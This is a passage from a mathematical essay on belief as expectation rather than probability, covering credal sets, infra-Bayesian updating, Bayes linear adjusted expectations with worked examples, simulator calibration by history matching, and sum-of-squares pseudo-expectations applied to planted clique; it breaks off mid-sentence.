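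The equivalence therefore returns with credal sets in place of single distributions, but it is incomplete in both directions. Suppose one agent knows that a bent coin has either a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, while another allows any chance from 20% to 80%. Their sets of distributions differ, but their prices are identical, because adding mixtures of a set's members never changes its lowest mean. A non-convex set can thus contain information that is lost in the prices.

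A set of desirable gambles can also represent a preference that doesn't show up in prices. Zaffalon and Miranda describe two people who both price a $1 ticket on heads at 50 cents. The first accepts all gambles whose payoffs on heads and tails add up to more than zero, and no others. The second accepts those gambles too, along with any that lose some amount on heads and win the same amount on tails. Both have the same price for every gamble, but the second prefers tails when everything else is equal.

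Even a lean this small matters when something with probability 0 happens. In the integer lottery, "the number is at most 4" has price 0. Suppose the agent learns that it is true. Zaffalon and Miranda show that an agent with only lower prices then has no opinion about which of the four numbers came up. A set of desirable gambles can include bets that are cancelled unless the number is at most 4, and the agent can still use these afterwards.

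### Two agents that agree about every event

With a single distribution, the probabilities of events determine the expectation of every bounded quantity. But with a credal set, bounds on the probabilities of events may not determine the lower expectation of even a very simple quantity.

A weekend can have 0, 1 or 2 wet days. One agent allows every distribution that gives each of these outcomes a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022) calls this a probability interval model. When plotted, these distributions form a hexagon. A second agent allows only the distributions in the triangle with corners (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), where the numbers are the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 wet days. The triangle's corners are alternate corners of the hexagon.

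For both agents, each single outcome has a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Each pair of outcomes has a probability between 0.5 and 0.8, since it happens exactly when the remaining outcome does not. The agents therefore have the same buying and selling prices for every ticket on an event. But suppose a ticket pays $1 for each wet day:

| Probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 wet days | Expected number of wet days | Allowed by |
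|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.3 | both agents |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.8 | both agents |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9 | both agents |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | hexagon agent only |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.1 | hexagon agent only |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.2 | hexagon agent only |

The lowest mean is always at a corner, so the hexagon agent will pay up to 70 cents and the triangle agent up to 80 cents.

The expected number of wet days is P(at least one) + P(two). For both agents, the lowest values of these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2, which sum to 0.7. The hexagon contains a distribution that reaches both lows at once. No distribution in the triangle does, since the one with the lowest chance of at least one wet day gives two wet days a probability of 0.3, and the one with the lowest chance of two wet days gives at least one a probability of 0.7. The bounds on events do not determine whether a single distribution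 can reach both lows.

Halpern and Pucella generalize this kind of example into a theorem about what a language can express. Sentences in their first language compare weighted sums of the likelihoods of events, such as "the likelihood of rain plus twice the likelihood of wind is at least 1". Sentences in their second language do the same with the expectations of payoffs built from indicators. If likelihood means probability under a single distribution, the rule that expectations add up lets anyone translate a sentence about expectations into one about likelihoods, and the translation's length is at most proportional to the original's. If the languages instead describe lower probabilities and lower expectations over a set of distributions, the expectation language is strictly more expressive, because some of its sentences have no translation, such as the claim that the lower expectation of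 the sum of two indicators is greater than 1/2.

The difference disappears again for two other ways of grading belief. A *belief function*, from the theory of Dempster and Shafer, spreads weight over sets of worlds as well as over single worlds. The belief in an event is the total weight on sets that lie entirely inside it. The hexagon agent's bounds come from a belief function that puts 0.2 on each outcome, 0.1 on each pair and 0.1 on all three together. For instance, its belief in "at least one wet day" is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5. To find the lower expectation of a payoff, one multiplies each weight by the smallest payoff in its set:

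0.2 × (0 + 1 + 2) + 0.1 × (0 + 0 + 1) + 0.1 × 0 = 0.7.

A belief function thus fixes the price of every payoff, and the two languages are equally expressive. The triangle agent's opinions don't form a belief function. The languages are also equally expressive for *possibility measures*, which give "A or B" the higher of the grades of A and B. But in both cases, Halpern and Pucella's translation can make a sentence exponentially longer, and they do not know of a shorter translation.

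Halpern and Pucella show that deciding whether a sentence can be true is NP-complete in both languages, as it is in ordinary propositional logic, so the extra expressiveness does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

These results are a good argument against describing an imprecise agent by bounds on the probabilities of events. They are a weaker argument against starting from probabilities, because the triangle is a set of probability distributions, which one can store as its three corners. A probabilities-first theorist only has to accept that the basic belief is a set of distributions, and that a list of intervals doesn't always fully describe that set.

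### Infra-Bayesian beliefs

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of learning and decision developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, goes further in treating belief as a function on payoffs. The 2020 post *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution to *nonrealizability*. The usual guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the environment exactly, which is implausible if the environment contains the learner itself, or other agents at least as complicated. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the environment unspecified, and the agent evaluates each plan by the worst case the hypothesis permits.

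A credal set can already express an incomplete hypothesis, but it is awkward to update. Take Daniel Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls, where 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets $1. Otherwise, the agent learns that it is not yellow and chooses to bet on red or black, again to win $1. Let q be the probability of black, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is then 2/3 − q.

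An agent that plans ahead sees that betting on black will earn q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 of a dollar on average, whatever q is, while betting on red might earn as little as 1/3 on average, so it plans to bet on black. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and conditions every distribution in its set on this fact. The probability of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1, so red has the better worst case. The agent abandons its plan and bets on red, even though the plan had already taken into account the possibility that the ball was not yellow.

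Infra-Bayesian updating prevents the reversal by keeping a record of the branch that did not happen. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, set out the finite case. In place of a distribution μ, the agent holds an *affine measure*, which values a payoff f at

λE_μ[f] + b,

where λ is a non-negative scale factor and b a non-negative offset. An *infradistribution* is a set of these, and the agent values f at the lowest number that any member of the set gives. When an observation rules out some worlds, the agent deletes their probability and adds to b the payoff it would have expected from them.

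In the urn, each value of q leaves a weight of 1/3 on red, a weight of q on black and an offset of 2/3 − q. The bet on black is worth q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3, while the bet on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − q), which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent still prefers the bet on black, as it planned to.

These values no longer obey the rules for lower previsions. If the bet on black paid $2, it would be worth 2q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 + q, and the worst case would still be 2/3. Doubling the bet does not raise its value, so the agent's beliefs have to specify values for payoffs of different sizes and not only a price per unit. The offset also depends on what the agent would have earned if the ball had been yellow. Two agents with the same evidence about the urn can therefore have different beliefs because they stood to gain different amounts. This is a problem for anyone who wants beliefs to be about the facts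 alone.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, since no other points can affect the lowest value. When each hypothesis is a single distribution and the agent weights the hypotheses by probability, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian. In an environment where the agent had no basis for assigning probabilities to some of the uncertainty, its worst-case losses were lower than those of classical learners. This is encouraging but unsurprising, because the agent chooses actions by their worst case. So far the implementation covers only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which actions do not change any lasting state.

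The theory has advanced faster. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on the *regret* of such learners for a broad class of problems. Regret is how far a learner's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing the true hypothesis from the start. The paper's results do not address how much computation the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) addresses this question for a case close to the expectations-first view. In each round the learner chooses an action and observes an outcome, both of which are points in a ball, and its reward is a linear function of the two. A hypothesis consists of linear equations that relate the action to the *mean* outcome. An adversary can choose any distribution whose mean satisfies these equations, and can choose a different one every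 round.

Kosoy and Pathak's learner keeps track of the region of action and mean outcome combinations that its observations support. It picks the action with the best worst case. Outcomes outside the region still count as possible, but the learner raises their reward so that they weigh less in the worst case. It repeats that action until the running average of the outcomes strays too far from the region, then enlarges the region. The number of enlargements grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T. Total regret grows roughly as √T, so playing four times as many rounds only about doubles it, and no learner can do better except by logarithmic factors. The computation takes polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak first reached T^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved this to √T.

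The problem becomes NP-hard with either of two small changes: the outcomes come from a simplex (the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list) instead of a ball, or the actions come from a general polytope. So although an agent whose hypotheses mention only expectations has less to specify, it may still face a computation it cannot carry out.

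## How can an agent learn if it holds only means and covariances?

An agent whose only belief is an estimate of 3 wet days in ten cannot tell, after a wet first day, whether the other nine are now more or less likely to be wet. An agent with a full distribution would apply Bayes' theorem, but it would first need a weight for each of the 1,024 worlds. *Bayes linear analysis* needs far fewer numbers, because the agent states only a variance for each quantity and a covariance for each pair alongside its estimates. It then learns by fitting straight lines. Michael Goldstein, a statistician at Durham University, first published the method in 1981, and Goldstein and Wooff's *Bayes Linear Statistics* (2007) covers it at book length.

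The *variance* Var(X) is the expectation of (X − E[X])², and its square root is the standard deviation. The *covariance* Cov(X, D) is the expectation of (X − E[X])(D − E[D]), which is positive if the agent expects X to be above its mean when D is above its own. Variances and covariances are expectations, so an expectations-first agent can state them directly, as it states a mean. *Partial specification* means stating only the means, variances and covariances that the agent feels able to judge. Cumming and Vernon point out that someone who writes down a distribution for X also commits to the expectations of X², X³ and every higher power, and may not believe all of them.

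### Fitting the line

Suppose the agent wants to know X and will observe D. It looks for a rule of the form a + bD, and chooses a and b before seeing the data so as to minimise

E[(X − a − bD)²].

Squared error is smallest when the average error is zero, so a must equal E[X] − bE[D]. The rule is then E[X] + b(D − E[D]), and its expected squared error is

Var(X) − 2b Cov(X, D) + b² Var(D).

This is lowest at b = Cov(X, D)/Var(D). The resulting rule is the *adjusted expectation* of X:

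E_D[X] = E[X] + Cov(X, D) Var(D)⁻¹ (D − E[D]).

The expected squared error that remains is the *adjusted variance*:

Var_D(X) = Var(X) − Cov(X, D) Var(D)⁻¹ Cov(D, X).

For example, let X be the temperature in a greenhouse, with mean 10 and variance 4. A thermometer reads D, which is X plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The agent therefore expects a reading of 10, with variance 4 + 1 = 5, and the covariance of X and D is 4. If the thermometer reads 13, the new mean is

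10 + (4/5) × (13 − 10) = 12.4,

and the new variance is 4 − 4²/5 = 0.8. The agent moves four fifths of the way towards the reading because four fifths of the reading's variance comes from the temperature itself.

The same formulas work for several observations at once if D is a list and Var(D) is the matrix of its variances and covariances. The inverse of this matrix keeps the agent from counting shared information twice. If a second thermometer with independent noise also reads 13, the mean rises only from 12.4 to about 12.67, and the variance falls to about 0.44.

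Geometry shows why no other line does better. Treat each quantity as a point, and let the squared distance between two points be the expected square of their difference. The rules a + bD form a flat surface, and the adjusted expectation is the point on this surface nearest to X. The line from X to that point meets the surface at a right angle, which here means that the remaining error, X − E_D[X], has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with D, so no further multiple of D can reduce it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the original variance of 4 is the sum of 3.2, the variance explained by the thermometer reading, and 0.8, the variance of the remaining error.

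The adjusted variance does not depend on the reading, so the agent can work out how much a thermometer would help before buying it. But a reading of 30 would move the agent's expectation to 26 and still leave the variance at 0.8, even though 30 is about nine standard deviations from the reading it expected. Most people would suspect a broken thermometer. Cumming and Vernon therefore treat diagnostic checks, such as comparing the observations with what the agent expected to see, as an important part of the method.

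### When the line gives ordinary conditioning

The rule also works for events, through their indicators. Let P(A) = 0.3, P(D) = 0.5 and P(A and D) = 0.2. The covariance of the two indicators is 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the variance of D's indicator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If D happens, the adjusted expectation of A is

0.3 + (0.05/0.25) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4,

which is the ordinary conditional probability, 0.2/0.5. If D does not happen, the rule gives 0.2, which is again correct.

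The agreement is exact because D's indicator takes only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points. More generally, suppose the data are the indicators of a *partition*, a list of events of which exactly one will happen. Any rule that assigns one number to each event is a weighted sum of these indicators, so the agent can consider only weighted sums without excluding any such rule.

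This result ties the method to de Finetti's account of conditioning. He defined the expectation of X given an event as the number an agent would state if it incurred the squared-error penalty only when the event happened. *Discussion*, from the documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package for approximating slow computer models, describes adjusted expectation as generalising this idea to data that need not form a partition. The slides for Goldstein's *Temporal coherence* present ordinary Bayesian analysis as one of many special cases of the Bayes linear method, with no privileged status.

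That special case can require a great many numbers, though. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and let A be the event that they match. The agent sees both coins and uses one indicator for each as its data. Each indicator is uncorrelated with A, since the coins are equally likely to match whichever way one of them lands. The adjusted expectation of A therefore stays at 1/2 even after the agent sees two heads. If the agent adds the product of the two indicators to its data, the rule gives the correct value of A. But n yes-or-no observations have 2ⁿ possible combinations, so an agent that wants full conditioning on all of them must include every product, and then it needs the long list of numbers it wanted to avoid.

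### What a straight line misses

Continuous data can hide information in the same way. Let D be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let X = D². The data determine X completely. But E[X] = 2/3 and

Cov(X, D) = E[D³] − E[D²]E[D] = 0,

so the adjusted expectation is 2/3 whatever the agent observes. The adjusted variance also stays at its original value of 2/9, when an agent that conditioned on D would have no uncertainty left.

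The agent can fix this by adding D² to the data. D² has a covariance of 2/9 with X and a variance of 2/9, and it is uncorrelated with D, so the rule becomes 2/3 + (D² − 2/3) = D². The agent needs more beliefs to do this, because the variance of D² depends on E[D⁴] and its covariance with D depends on E[D³]. It also has to suspect that D² matters, which its existing means and covariances don't indicate.

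In practice, statisticians use squared quantities to learn about variances, since a variance is the expectation of a square. Randell, Goldstein and Jonathan did this in *Bayes linear variance structure learning for inspection of large scale physical systems*, where they modelled corrosion in 64 pipework components on an offshore platform. They had only 174 measurements of wall thickness, spread irregularly over 83 months, and did not trust their initial guesses for the variances in the model. They therefore used squared combinations of the measurements as data about the variances. The resulting forecasts of how long the pipes would last differed materially from those of a model that kept the initial variances.

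A more troubling failure occurs when the line leaves the range of possible values. Let P(A) = 0.1, let D have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.2. The adjusted expectation of A is 0.1 + 0.2D, so observing D = −1 gives A a "probability" of −0.1. The original beliefs are coherent, since the following distribution produces all of them:

| D | Probability of this value | Adjusted expectation of A | True conditional probability of A |
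|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Of all lines fitted to these four points, this one has the smallest expected squared error, 0.05. But −0.1 is an incoherent price for A, because stating 0 instead would lower the squared-error penalty whether or not A happens.

### Keeping answers within the allowed values

Astfalck, Bird and Williamson (2024), in *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference*, propose a general repair. The agent specifies a set C of allowed answers, such as numbers that are not negative, or curves that never fall. It calculates the adjusted expectation as usual. If the result lies outside C, the agent reports the nearest point q inside it, where the squared distance is

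(E_D[X] − q)ᵀ Var_D(X)⁻¹ (E_D[X] − q).

Under this distance, a change of a given size counts for less in a quantity the agent is unsure of than in one it has pinned down. The distance also takes account of how the quantities vary together. In one example, the agent has two quantities that cannot be negative, but the data give them adjusted expectations of 1.68 and −1.17. The two quantities have an adjusted covariance of 0.123, and the second has an adjusted variance of 0.423. Raising the second by 1.17, to 0, therefore raises the first by 1.17 × 0.123/0.423 ≈ 0.34. The reported answer is (2.02, 0), whereas replacing only the negative number with 0 would give (1.68, 0).

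If more data arrive, the agent updates the original, unrestricted numbers and then applies the restriction again, so the order in which it receives the data does not affect its final answer.

Astfalck and colleagues tried the method on a simulator of subsidies for planting trees in the UK. The simulator takes five payment rates and a total budget, and predicts the area planted over 150 years, which can never fall. They fitted an ordinary Bayes linear approximation to 366 runs and tested it on two policies outside those runs. Its typical errors were 2.86 and 2.10 million hectares. Requiring the curves never to fall reduced these to 1.72 and 1.90 million, and added about half a second of computing. Two policies are a small test, but a larger one with six artificial curves also supported the method. In that test, it was about as accurate as a specialised technique for rising curves, except on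 a curve with a sudden jump, and ran many times faster.

They also estimated daily COVID-19 deaths across local authorities from the counts for 17 June 2020. The ordinary method produced negative estimates for some areas. The restricted method removed the negative estimates and also changed those for neighbouring areas, because the beliefs it used linked nearby areas.

The treatment of variance is less convincing, because the method makes each mean acceptable individually but can leave it inconsistent with its variance. Moving an answer into the allowed set reduces its variance, by default multiplying it by 1/(1 + z²), where z is the distance moved in standard deviations. The event with a "probability" of −0.1 would get mean 0 and a variance of about 0.042, but an event with probability 0 has variance 0. In the example with two quantities, the second gets mean 0 and variance 0.0154. This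 is impossible for a quantity that cannot be negative and has an upper limit, because any real chance of a positive value would raise its mean.

### The normal distribution in disguise?

A Bayesian who gives the quantities a joint normal distribution would calculate the same means and variances as a Bayes linear agent. A critic can therefore object that the agent tacitly assumes a normal distribution.

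Astfalck and colleagues reply that the formula for the mean is correct for a much larger class of models. It gives the Bayesian answer whenever that answer is a linear function of the data, which includes many standard models for counts and proportions. The wet days can illustrate this. Suppose each day has the same unknown chance M of being wet, the days are independent once M is known, and every value of M from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. M then has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The number K of wet days in ten has mean 5 and variance 10, and its covariance with M is 10/12. After observing K, the adjusted expectation of M is

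1/2 + (1/12)(K − 5) = (K + 1)/12,

which is exactly the Bayesian answer, although nothing in the problem has a normal distribution. The variance matches only on average. Its adjusted value is always 1/72, or about 0.014, while the true posterior variance is about 0.006 after no wet days and 0.019 after five.

An agent that holds only means and covariances can also guarantee its expected error. In the greenhouse, the straight line has an expected squared error of 0.8 under *every* distribution with the stated means, variances and covariances. No other rule does better if the distribution is normal, so an agent that knows only these numbers cannot guarantee an error below 0.8 with any rule. mogp-emulator gives the corresponding Bayesian result, that the adjusted variance is an upper bound on the posterior variance a full Bayesian should expect. The normal distribution is therefore the agent's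 worst case rather than something it believes. The guarantee is weaker when the agent knows more than means and covariances. For the event with a negative "probability", for example, replacing −0.1 with 0 is an improvement under any distribution.

The agent also can't draw the other conclusions that depend on a normal distribution. After a reading of 13, someone who assumed a normal distribution would give a 95% chance that the temperature was between about 10.6 and 14.2. A Bayes linear agent has to use inequalities that hold for all distributions. Before it reads the thermometer, it can say that the estimate it will make from the reading will be off by less than three standard deviations, or about 2.7 degrees, with probability at least 8/9. This is a much less precise claim, but it follows from the agent's beliefs.

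Goldstein presents Bayes linear analysis both as an approximation to a full Bayesian analysis and as a replacement for it, and supports the second reading with a separate argument that links adjusted expectations to the beliefs an agent will later hold. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, takes a more conciliatory position. A careful full analysis is the "gold standard", and Bayes linear analysis is meant to keep its most important features while being nearly as simple as a quick pragmatic calculation.

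Treating the line as an approximation works well for someone who has a distribution but finds it too slow to update. It works less well for an agent that never had a distribution, because there is nothing to approximate. But the examples above make it hard to regard the line as the whole of rational learning, since the agent that arrived at −0.1 knew that A was an event and updated by a rule that didn't use that knowledge.

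An agent can also combine conditioning with linear fitting. In *Bayes linear kinematics and Bayes linear Bayes Graphical Models*, Goldstein and Shaw (2004) let the agent hold full distributions for some individual quantities and update those by conditioning. The agent then uses linear fitting to carry the changes over to its other beliefs. They illustrate this with tests of software reliability.

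### Calibrating a particle simulator

*Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching* (Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows that partial beliefs can be used on a large problem. It studies two simulators, Ahadic and Pythia, of how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that detectors record. Ahadic has 19 adjustable parameters and Pythia has 23. The goal was to find every combination of settings that could reproduce 432 measurements from the Large Electron Positron collider. Testing Ahadic at every combination of its parameters' highest and lowest values would take 2¹⁹ = 524,288 runs, and each run simulates hundreds of thousands of collisions.

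They treated the simulator's output at an untried setting as a random quantity. Its prior mean is a simple polynomial in the parameters, and its covariance with the output at another setting shrinks as the two settings get further apart. The completed runs are the data, D. The adjusted expectation predicts the output at any new setting, and the adjusted variance measures how uncertain that prediction is. The slow step is inverting Var(D), which they need to do only once. Each prediction after that typically takes about a ten-millionth of a second.

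For each setting, the researchers calculated

(prediction − measurement)² / (adjusted variance + measurement variance + simulator variance),

where the last term allows for flaws in the simulator and random variation between runs. They discarded settings for which the square root of this ratio was above 3. They then ran the simulator at 800 of the surviving settings, fitted new and more accurate predictions to the smaller region, and repeated the process. A setting that badly misses one measurement is out regardless of the others, so they did not have to predict all 432 outputs.

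| | Ahadic | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 19 | 23 |
| Runs used for fitting in each round | 300 | 350 |
| Outputs predicted, over all rounds | 127 | 185 |
| Rounds | 3 | 5 |
| Share of the original volume remaining | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

In the late rounds, simulator runs at the surviving settings matched at least 390 of the 432 measurements, most of which the researchers had not used for fitting. The volumes are approximate because they come from boxes drawn around the sampled settings. For some pairs of Ahadic's parameters, the surviving settings formed two separate clusters, and a search for a single best fit might have found only one.

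Iskauskas and colleagues did not assume normal distributions because they doubted that the assumption would be accurate, or even appropriate, for such a complex system. But they still relied on distributions in two places. Their cut-off of 3 comes from a theorem that any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean. They also estimated how quickly the covariances shrink with distance by finding the most probable value, which requires a probability model.

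The surviving region does not show which of the settings inside it are more probable. This is enough to find out what the measurements rule out, but some later studies will need a probability distribution over the settings. The researchers suggest building an approximate one from the mean and covariances of the surviving settings, using normal distributions, and warn that the user must then check whether normality is a reasonable assumption.

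## Can an agent be held only to the consistency it is able to check?

Coherence requires an agent to know a great deal of mathematics. In *Computational Bayesianism, Sums of Squares, and Unicorns*, Barak (2016) asks whether it makes sense to talk about the probability that 2⁸¹⁷¹²³⁵⁷ − 1 is prime. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the number is prime and nothing otherwise. The ticket pays the same amount in every world, so that amount is its only coherent price. An agent that prices it at 10 cents has a sure loss of 90 cents if the number is prime and 10 cents if it is not.

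Philosophers call the demand that an agent know every logical consequence of its beliefs *logical omniscience*. It applies whether the agent starts from expectations or probabilities, since a probability distribution must also give probability 1 to anything true in every world.

Checking coherence can be hard even when an agent has only a few beliefs. Suppose an agent considers n yes-or-no questions and assigns probability 1 to each of several statements such as "A or B or not C". The agent is coherent exactly when some world makes every statement true, because a distribution that agrees with these beliefs must put all its weight on such worlds. Deciding whether such a world exists is 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. Checking coherence is therefore NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also quickly solve 3-SAT and tens of thousands of equivalent problems.

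Nobody has proved that no fast method exists. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls this question, P versus NP, the biggest open problem in mathematics, and he believes that there is no fast method. The known methods improved in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the conjecture that 3-SAT takes time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c > 0. But the new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), still has an exponent only slightly smaller than n, at roughly n log log n/√(log n).

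### Gambles an agent can certify

Starting from expectations does suggest a way to demand less. The case for coherence relies on facts of the form "this gamble can never lose", and one could require the agent to respect such a fact only if it is able to verify it.

Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, develop this idea for gambles that are polynomials in quantities that can take any real value. The usual theory of desirable gambles requires an agent to accept every gamble that cannot lose. It may not be obvious whether this is one:

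4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴.

But the polynomial is equal to

(2x² + xy − 2y²)² + (2xy + y²)²,

so it is never negative, and the agent should accept it whatever it believes about x and y.

Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, while deciding whether it is a sum of squares takes polynomial time. The gamble in this example is a weighted sum of products of pairs drawn from x², xy and y², and the weights form a symmetric matrix Q. Several matrices give the same polynomial, because x² times y² equals xy times xy. The gamble is a sum of squares exactly when at least one of these matrices is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that qᵀQq ≥ 0 for every real vector q. Semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming, can search for such a matrix efficiently.

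Benavoli and colleagues therefore require the agent to accept every sum of squares up to a chosen degree, and to refuse any gamble that always loses and whose negative is a sum of squares. As usual, the agent must also accept sums and positive multiples of the gambles it accepts. But they do not call the agent irrational for refusing a gamble that cannot lose, or even for accepting one that must lose, if the gamble has no certificate of this kind.

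Such gambles exist. For example,

1 + x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y²

never pays less than 26/27, but it is not a sum of squares. David Hilbert proved in 1888 that every non-negative polynomial is a sum of squares in only three cases: when there is one variable, when the degree is two, and when there are two variables and the degree is four.

### A matrix in place of a distribution

An agent that obeys the weaker rules need not have a probability distribution. If it has a single price for each gamble, it holds a number for each product of powers of its quantities, up to the chosen degree. With one quantity and powers up to the fourth, these moments form the matrix

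| | 1 | x | x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | E[x] | E[x²] |
| **x** | E[x] | E[x²] | E[x³] |
| **x²** | E[x²] | E[x³] | E[x⁴] |

The expectation of (a + bx + cx²)² is qᵀMq, where q is the vector (a, b, c) and M is the matrix of the agent's expectations for the pairwise products of 1, x and x². The agent gives every such square a non-negative price exactly when M is positive semidefinite. An agent with separate buying and selling prices has a closed convex set of such matrices, which replaces the credal set.

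If the degree is two, the agent holds only means and expectations of pairwise products, and the test is exact by Hilbert's theorem. A Bayes linear agent whose quantities can take any real value is therefore fully coherent if its covariance matrix is positive semidefinite, because some normal distribution has those means and covariances.

At higher degrees, the test can miss inconsistencies. If E[x] = 1 and E[x²] = 1, the variance is 0, so under any actual distribution x is certain to be 1 and E[x⁴] = 1. But the matrix also passes with E[x³] = 1 and E[x⁴] = 2, or any larger fourth moment. If the agent adds the fifth and sixth powers, the larger matrix forces E[x⁴] to be 1, but E[x⁶] can still be too large.

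The weaker rules still give safe bounds. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial judgements are coherent, the buying prices it derives from sums of squares are never higher than those it would derive with unlimited computation, and its selling prices are never lower. But in this example the agent would not sell x⁴ at any finite price, even though x⁴ is certain to be 1.

### Three signs that disagree too much

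Computer scientists call the same object a *pseudo-expectation*. A pseudo-expectation of degree d assigns a number Ẽ[p] to every polynomial p of degree at most d. It is linear, Ẽ[1] = 1, and Ẽ[p²] ≥ 0 whenever p² has degree at most d. If the quantities can take only certain values, it must also satisfy the equations that express this restriction.

Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be 1 or −1, so that x₁² = x₂² = x₃² = 1. Suppose an agent gives each a mean of 0 and each pairwise product an expectation of −1/2. Its moment matrix is

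| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₁** | 0 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **x₂** | 0 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| **x₃** | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

This passes the test, because the expectation of (a + bx₁ + cx₂ + ex₃)² is

a² + ½[(b − c)² + (c − e)² + (b − e)²],

which is never negative. But no distribution has these moments. If all three signs agree, the products x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ sum to 3. Otherwise two signs agree and the third differs, and the products sum to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The expected sum therefore has to be at least −1, and the agent's is −3/2.

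If p is the chance that all three signs agree, then

3p − (1 − p) = −3/2,

which gives p = −1/8. The agent would pay someone 12.5 cents to take away a ticket that pays $1 if the signs agree, although that ticket cannot lose.

The agent would discover its mistake at degree four. Let s be the sum of the three products. Since 1 + s is always 0 or 4, its square is always 4(1 + s). The agent's expectation for this square is 4 × (1 − 3/2) = −2, which is negative, so it fails the test. In general, with n signs, every pseudo-expectation of degree 2n comes from a real distribution, because the indicator of each world is a polynomial of degree at most n and equals its own square. Raising the degree extends the agent's beliefs from a few moments to a full distribution, but the computation time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of the degree.

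The degree-two beliefs are still useful. The *Max-Cut* problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. For a triangle, this means choosing three signs so that as many pairs as possible disagree. The agent expects 9/4 disagreements, but at most 2 are possible. Michel Goemans and David Williamson's algorithm draws three normal variables with the agent's means and covariances and keeps only their signs. Each pair of signs then differs with probability 2/3, so each product has expectation −1/3 and the products sum to −1. The algorithm thus turns the incoherent beliefs into a real distribution, which in this case always gives a best cut.

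### Beliefs about a hidden clique

Barak proposes that a pseudo-expectation can represent what an observer with limited computing power believes. In Windows on Theory's *A different type of pseudo*, he considers a logical formula with exactly one satisfying assignment of truth values. An observer that cannot find this assignment might want to give the seventh variable a 60% chance of being true. But it can see that each clause of the formula must hold, so it has to give each clause probability 1, and the only probability distribution that does so puts all its weight on the solution. A pseudo-expectation can assign 1 to each clause and 0.6 to the seventh variable.

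Barak and Steurer (2016), in *Proofs, beliefs and algorithms through the lens of Sum of Squares*, apply the same reading to a hidden *clique*, a group of points in a network that are all linked to one another. In their description, the algorithm's beliefs start out uniform and converge on the clique the longer it computes, even though it receives no new information.

For example, suppose a coin is tossed for each pair among a million people to decide whether they know each other. The largest clique, or group who all know one another, then almost certainly has fewer than 40 members. Someone then picks 100 people at random and introduces them all to one another. The list of who knows whom determines who these 100 people are, but finding them, which is called the *planted clique* problem, is hard.

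Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, describes how a limited observer could estimate whether person 17 belongs to a clique of 100 people, all of whom know one another, in a population of a million. The starting probability is 0.0001. If person 17 knows fewer than 99 people, it falls to 0. If persons 17 and 27 don't know each other, the probability that both are members is 0. If person 17 knows 501,000 people, Bayes' theorem raises the probability only to about 0.00012, because the average is about 500,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and members know only about 50 more people than others do. The observer could then count triangles and more complicated patterns.

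Barak also requires the estimates to be *calibrated*. If someone repeatedly generates networks with a planted clique, the observer's estimates of every simple function of the network and the clique must match the truth on average.

To prove that the sum-of-squares method fails, researchers take a network without a planted clique and construct a pseudo-expectation that describes a large clique anyway. Barak compares this to having beliefs about a unicorn's eye colour. If the pseudo-expectation passes every test up to degree d, no sum-of-squares argument of that degree can rule the clique out. Earlier researchers worked out its estimates one pattern at a time and got only as far as degree four. Barak and five co-authors instead required the estimates to be calibrated and to be simple functions of the network, which determines them. Most of the work was in proving that the estimate of a square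 is never negative.

For n people, Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, report that the degree-d method cannot find cliques of size up to

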